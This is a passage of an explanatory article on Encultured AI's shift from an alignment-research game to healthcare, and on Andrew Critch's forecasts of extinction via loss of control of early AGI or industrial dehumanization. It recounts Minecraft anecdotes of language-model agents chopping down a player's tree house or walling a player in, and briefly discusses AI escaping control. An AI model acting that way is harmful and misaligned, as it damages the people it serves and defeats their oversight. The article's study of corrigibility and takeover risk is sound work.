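Other researchers have since taken the cheaper route of using an existing game engine. EleutherAI's *Alignment MineTest* uses Minetest, an open-source engine similar to *Minecraft*, to study corrigibility, which roughly means an AI's tendency to let its operators correct it or shut it down. The project began by adding to Minetest the standard interfaces researchers use to train agents in a virtual world.

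*Detecting AI agent failure modes in simulations* describes a *Minecraft* experiment that is closer to Encultured's interest in boundaries. The researchers told an AI agent to produce as many diamond blocks as possible within a 100-by-100-block area, and to affect nothing outside it. This tests both whether the agent can do the job and whether it respects the limit. However, the researchers drew the boundary and explained it to the agent, whereas Encultured's founders wanted AI systems that could recognise boundaries from the behaviour of the creatures living within them.

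In some anecdotes, language models have also helped *Minecraft* players too literally. One player asked for wood, and the AI chopped down the player's wooden tree house. Another asked for protection, and the AI tried to wall the player in. A forum user proposed letting such an AI play with people and checking whether the world was still fun afterwards, which is close to Encultured's test. Another user warned that language models can recognize *Minecraft* as a game, and that people sometimes find it acceptable to be a bit of a jerk in a game.

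Multi-agent work has moved in the same direction. In December 2024 a news article described a *Minecraft* world in which AI agents had formed a civilisation with a culture, a religion and taxes. Earlier that year, forum users discussing experiments on whole societies of AI systems suggested using games that already had players, and one of them noticed that they had returned to Critch's original idea. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports a growing body of multi-agent research, and cites an argument that researchers need to study groups of agents over long periods in rich environments.

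None of these projects combines everything the founders wanted: soft bodies, a lasting culture and crowds of people playing for fun. But these projects didn't need a hit game before they could run an experiment.

### What Encultured built

Encultured AI does not appear to have released a game to the public, though it did try to hire people to make one. In an application form for several game-developer jobs, the company told candidates that "we've got a lot of building to do". The form does not show how far the work got.

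About two years after the announcement, a reader noticed that the company had moved to healthcare and asked Critch what had happened to the game. The reader also asked whether another team could continue from Encultured's "designs & prototype(s)". This may mean that the company had something playable, or the reader may have assumed so. No reply appears under the announcement.

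## The turn to healthcare

Encultured AI turned to healthcare sometime between August 2022, when it announced the game, and October 2024, when Critch explained why he was working in healthcare. Biographies of Critch do little to date the change more precisely. An undated one on Tech Policy Press describes Encultured as "a small AI-focussed video game company". A Singapore government biography dated 4 December 2023 names him as Encultured's chief executive and mentions neither games nor healthcare.

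By the autumn of 2024 the healthcare work was public. A narrated version of Critch's essay, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, came out on 15 October. A month later the notes to a podcast interview, Doom Debates' *Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira* (2024), called HealthcareAgents "a new startup", although Critch's website describes it as the name under which Encultured now does business. Encultured's LessWrong entry, as edited on 30 December 2024, still gave a platform for safety experiments as the company's main strategy.

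Encultured wrote on its blog that it had begun with games to study how people and AI interact, and that it expected the results to be useful well beyond entertainment. Since then, it had considered healthcare "a likely next step for us after gaming". Critch gives many reasons for working in healthcare, but none of the founders seems to have explained publicly why the company gave up the game.

On its blog, Encultured also set a long-term goal, for 2027 and beyond, of "artificial general healthcare", meaning technology that could repair damage in many kinds of complex system, from cells and organs to whole people and perhaps groups of people. It suggested that the theory needed to heal internal conflicts such as autoimmune disorders, in which the body's defences attack its own tissue, might not differ much from the theory needed to heal a breakdown in politics. The company hoped only to be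 a healthy part of systems as large as a society, and did not expect to control them.

A weakness of the comparison is that political opponents may want incompatible things, and one side can gain from the other's defeat. The cells of a body nearly all carry the same genes and die if the body dies, so a doctor can usually assume that peace among them is good for all of them.

### Two routes to extinction

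Critch wrote *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* mainly for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. He starts by forecasting when developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. In October 2024, he gave a 20% chance that this would happen in 2025 and an 80% chance that it would happen before the end of 2029. He then puts humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at about 15% and divides the remaining 85% between two routes to extinction.

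| Outcome | Chance | When extinction would most likely become unavoidable | When the last people would then die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of an early AGI | 35% | Before 2030 (28%) | Before 2040 |
| Industrial dehumanization | 50% | 2030 to 2040 (40%) | 2040 to 2050 |
| Survival | 15% | | |

In the first route, people lose control of one of the first few AGI systems. Critch thinks the best protection would be regulation that allows a wide range of uses for AI but strictly forbids uncontrolled "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems take over AI research completely and keep improving themselves. He says little more about this danger because he believes effective altruists no longer neglect it.

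The second route begins after people have survived the first. Companies gradually automate a set of industries that can keep each other going without human workers or customers, much as in Critch's Production Web story. Critch calls this industrial dehumanization. People hand over control of the Earth step by step and eventually die from pollution, exhausted resources, war, or all of these.

Critch offers the percentages as his own judgement and doesn't derive them, but they help explain his choice of work. His figures imply that if humanity avoids losing control of early AGI, industrial dehumanization still kills everyone about 77% of the time (50 of the remaining 65 percentage points). Eliminating only the danger of losing control would therefore raise the chance of survival from 15% to about 23%, while eliminating only industrial dehumanization would raise it to 65%. This comparison ignores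 how hard each danger is to reduce, and a person might still save more lives by working on the smaller one if it were much easier to prevent.

### Why people might allow it

Most people would presumably object to an economy that was killing them, but Critch expects 1% to 10% to go along with it and grow more powerful as they do, until machines replace them too. He calls their attitude successionism, which means accepting that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. Thinking of AI as a new species is not enough to make someone a successionist in this sense.

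Critch describes several ways people arrive at this view. Some care more about their own aims, or their group's, than about what happens to everyone else, and others focus only on a short-term goal. Some think humanity deserves punishment for what it has done to the environment or to other cultures. Others would sacrifice humanity for a future in which technology has overcome the limits of human biology. Critch also expects some people to find it beautiful to give way to an AI they love, or to see AI systems as humanity's children and therefore its natural heirs. These groups could work together without agreeing on their motives or even revealing them.

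Critch does not think obedient AI would be enough, because a machine that does exactly what its owner wants will help a successionist owner as much as any other.

His evidence comes from conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, many of whom told him that humanity probably does not deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. From this he estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction in pursuit of other goals. Some prominent people in technology do hold this view. In 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", or prejudice in favour of one's own species. But Critch's conversations were not a survey, and people may say things about the fate of humanity that they would never act on. His figure for the whole population is a separate guess, since AI developers are an unusual group.

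One reader of the essay pointed out that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. The reader thought the main difficulty would be getting them to agree that extinction was approaching and on how to prevent it. The reader suggested using AI to help people work out what is true, which might do a lot of good if the decline took many years. Critch's own Production Web story gives this suggestion some support. In the story, competition keeps the companies going and people realise the danger too late, so extinction can happen even if nobody wants it.

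### Keeping the human economy strong

Critch divides industries by whom they serve. The machine economy consists of the industries needed to make and maintain machines, such as mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy serves people, not machines, and includes healthcare, farming, education, entertainment and care for the environment. He fears that after AGI the machine economy will thrive while the human economy declines. Tallinn had recently spoken about the same problem at a United Nations gathering in New York.

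Critch's remedy is for humanity to agree, worldwide and permanently, to protect the human economy. He describes this as a kind of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve its interests. Here humanity would be the special interest and would use its influence against machines. For this to work, companies in the human economy would have to earn a good share of the profits from AI over the next five years or so. They would then have the money to defend policies that keep people alive, and people's abilities might grow fast enough to keep pace with the machines.

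Critch sees three ways to help. People can start social movements that celebrate humanity, governments can require human involvement in industry, and entrepreneurs can build businesses that serve people. He concentrates on business, partly because he thinks successful companies would lobby for the laws and pay for the social events. He also thinks effective altruists neglect business. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he advises, he and his colleagues had begun giving grants to for-profit companies without taking shares in return.

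Critch cites the release of GPT-4 in ChatGPT as evidence that products can change minds. He thinks it did far more to make policymakers take AGI seriously than all the earlier reports and arguments, because most people find direct experience more convincing. He is probably right that the product had more effect. But that product was itself a powerful AI, so it made people notice powerful AI. A good medical service would show people that AI can help them, which is different from showing them that a machine economy may kill them in the 2030s.

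Critch also addresses the worry that useful products help the AI industry grow. He replies that if people do more good with present-day AI, they will be less desperate for superintelligence to solve their problems and have less reason to take risks to get it. But patients who benefit from today's AI may instead become eager for something better, especially if they are still ill.

### Why healthcare

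Any industry in the human economy would suit this strategy, and Critch says he would like to see good businesses in all of them. He prefers healthcare partly because it gives people more years of healthy life. He also repeats the 2022 argument that rival countries have little to fear from each other's medicine, but he now lists entertainment alongside education as a possible source of propaganda.

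His most technical reason concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as people want it to. In healthcare, a developer has to decide what that means when looking after someone conflicts with obeying them. Suppose a patient wants to refuse a drug because it makes her too tired to play with her children. An AI that optimizes only for her blood pressure might leave out the side effects or exaggerate the danger of refusing. One that optimizes only for her approval might agree with her and not mention her high risk of a stroke. Critch wants AI to help take care of people while respecting their autonomy and informed consent, which here would mean telling her about both the side effects and the stroke risk and leaving the decision to her.

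This setting is more serious than a simulated one because it involves real patients, and it is easier to see why a business would care about the result. However, Critch doesn't say how his company would measure whether its AI had struck the right balance, or how other developers would learn from its findings.

Critch hopes that health will prove to be a useful technical idea at every scale from cells to civilisations, as he and Hay suggested in 2022. He has since added immunology, which he calls an excellent model for keeping a society secure while power remains spread out. Immune cells defend the body without central control. Critch hopes that neurosymbolic AI, which combines the pattern-finding of neural networks with explicit logical rules, will help define health precisely enough to guide people at many scales. He also hopes to begin research between 2027 and 2030 on extending human life.

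Critch sees a 35% chance of extinction from early AGI, but he does not work full-time with the AI companies or governments trying to prevent it. He says that asking why overlooks most of the economy, and that he still spends between one and one and a half days a week on the control problem. More people now work on that problem than when he started. He believes he has been fairly good at predicting technology over the past ten years, so he would rather prepare for dangers that may not be obvious to others for another five or ten. One of them is the possible disappearance of the healthcare industry in the 2030s.

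He adds that he would find it rewarding to help people with their health even if humanity later destroyed itself. This is the most secure part of his case because it doesn't depend on any of the forecasts. It justifies running a good medical company, but it doesn't justify choosing that kind of company as a way to prevent extinction.

### What a patient could buy

A reader found the description on the company's website vague and asked Critch for an example of what HealthcareAgents did. He answered that a patient could hire the company to gather their medical records in one place, research a health question, and help them prepare good questions for a doctor's appointment. The company would build and use its AI tools while doing this work, but would not train AI on sensitive patient data. Afterwards the patient could have their data deleted or come back with another question.

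Critch compared the company to Picnic Health, which he described as matching patients with clinical trials. HealthcareAgents would do more general research and advocate for patients more broadly. In the essay, he says he wants to offer both patient advocacy and diagnostic care on a large scale, but the service he describes is mostly advocacy and leaves diagnosis to the doctor.

Encultured AI also hoped to work with doctors. On its undated *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare*, it offered a choice between patient advocacy and support for clinicians, and said it was mostly serving clients in the United States.

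The service is modest compared with a plan to preserve the human economy, but it involves a real person who may misunderstand the research, dislike the advice or want to keep something private. A company has to deal with these possibilities before it can offer anything more ambitious.

### Readers' objections

One commenter doubted that the two routes to extinction were separate. The commenter argued that if AI became powerful enough for people to lose control of it, it would also be powerful enough for somebody to kill everyone with it quickly, on purpose or by accident. A slow industrial decline would therefore never have time to cause extinction, even if developers had solved the control problem.

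Critch replied that he had counted the routes without overlap. If an AI escapes control and then builds a machine economy that kills everyone, he counts that under the 35%. The additional 50% covers only cases where nobody lost control of an early AGI. He agreed that if everyone were dead by 2035, loss of control would be the more likely cause, but said that industrial dehumanization could take until 2050. His reply clears up the arithmetic but does not really answer the point about a person or government using obedient AI to kill, which could cause human extinction well before 2050 without either a loss of control or a gradual change in the economy.

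The same commenter asked how people could keep control of regulation if they had no economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch said they couldn't, and that people must, almost by definition, keep some economic or political power over machines to survive. Healthcare is one place where they still have it, because patients are the final customers. He put the chance of success at 15%, the same as his figure for humanity's survival, and said that raising it was his main motivation.

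Critch's answer shows that he wants to preserve power people already have, and does not expect them to win it back later. But customers have influence only while they can pay. If machines do nearly all the work, most patients will need a source of money other than wages, such as shares, taxes on the machine economy or public insurance. A strong healthcare industry might lobby for such payments but could not fund them itself.

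Other readers thought the human economy would be too small to matter. One argued that machines can multiply so quickly that anything specific to humans would soon be a tiny part of the economy, and that people would survive only if the machines, or those who controlled them, chose to share the benefits. Another expected industries run by AI to consume all the resources, leaving nothing for healthcare even if people still ran it. Someone replied that Critch distinguished industries by whom they serve, not by who runs them, so AI systems might run hospitals that still served people. That is a fair reading of his categories, but it doesn't answer the worry about resources, because an AI-run hospital would still need electricity and equipment and would have to outbid the rest of the machine economy for them.

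Another comment questioned whether business was neglected, given how many people already work in these industries, though Critch had said only that effective altruists neglected it. Healthcare was an enormous industry long before HealthcareAgents existed, and it had plenty of money for lobbying and an obvious interest in keeping its customers alive. If that interest can protect humanity, one more start-up adds very little unless it does something other healthcare companies don't, such as showing them how to use AI well or persuading them to campaign about extinction.

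A later reader was blunter, writing that the essay "doesn't really make a full case". This reader had not believed the theory when the essay appeared and still did not. The reader also doubted that it had persuaded anyone to take up this work for the right reasons, even though people might come to worry about the same dangers in five or ten years. The criticism of the argument seems right, because Critch explains why a world without human industries would be dangerous and why he likes healthcare, but leaves out most of the steps by which a company that helps patients would lead to a permanent worldwide agreement to protect people from a machine economy.

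### New names and larger competitors

Encultured experimented with several names for its medical services. According to its waitlist form, visitors might have come from an advertisement for HealthcareAgents or BayesMed, or less often for CureWith, HealthyWith, HealWith or MedThrough. A notice for BayesMed described it as a business of Encultured AI, and described Encultured AI as a research and development company working on human–AI interaction and medical uses of AI.

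Critch's website also lists him as chief executive and co-founder of theMultiplicity.ai, as part of the same full-time job as Encultured and HealthcareAgents. It is unclear whether theMultiplicity.ai is another Encultured product or a separate company. According to its listing on G2, a software review site, a user asks a question once and receives a combined response from several leading models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The service summarises where the models agree and disagree, and has commands for ranking options and estimating quantities. Teams can use it together, and the cheapest paid plan costs $5 a month.

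The product deals with a situation from Critch's earlier research, in which one person directs several AI systems, but it has no special connection to medicine. Comparing the systems' answers can reveal that a confident reply is doubtful. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models may make the same mistakes.

Much larger companies have meanwhile started to offer health services to the public. The technology community AGI House reported in its newsletter that OpenAI had unveiled ChatGPT Health. In May 2026, *The Patient-Facing Health Copilot Race* (Dashevsky, 2026) described both OpenAI and Microsoft as offering AI health assistants for patients. Jared Dashevsky, a doctor in training who founded the publication Healthcare Huddle, had predicted that helping patients take part in their own care would be the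 busiest area of medical AI that year. He gave AI patient advocates as an example, which is very close to what Critch had offered in 2024. *AI Will Deliver Care to Billions and Break the System That Built It*, by the investment researchers Wright, Zercher and colleagues (2026), already called AI "pervasive" in care delivery.

This competition makes things harder for a small company, but it may help with part of Critch's larger aim, since he wanted healthcare to benefit from AI within about five years no matter who built the products. It supports his political argument less well, because he was relying on businesses whose profits depend on people being alive and well. OpenAI and Microsoft also sell AI to companies in every part of the machine economy, so they would have much less reason than a purely medical company to side with patients if the interests of patients and the machine economy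 conflicted.
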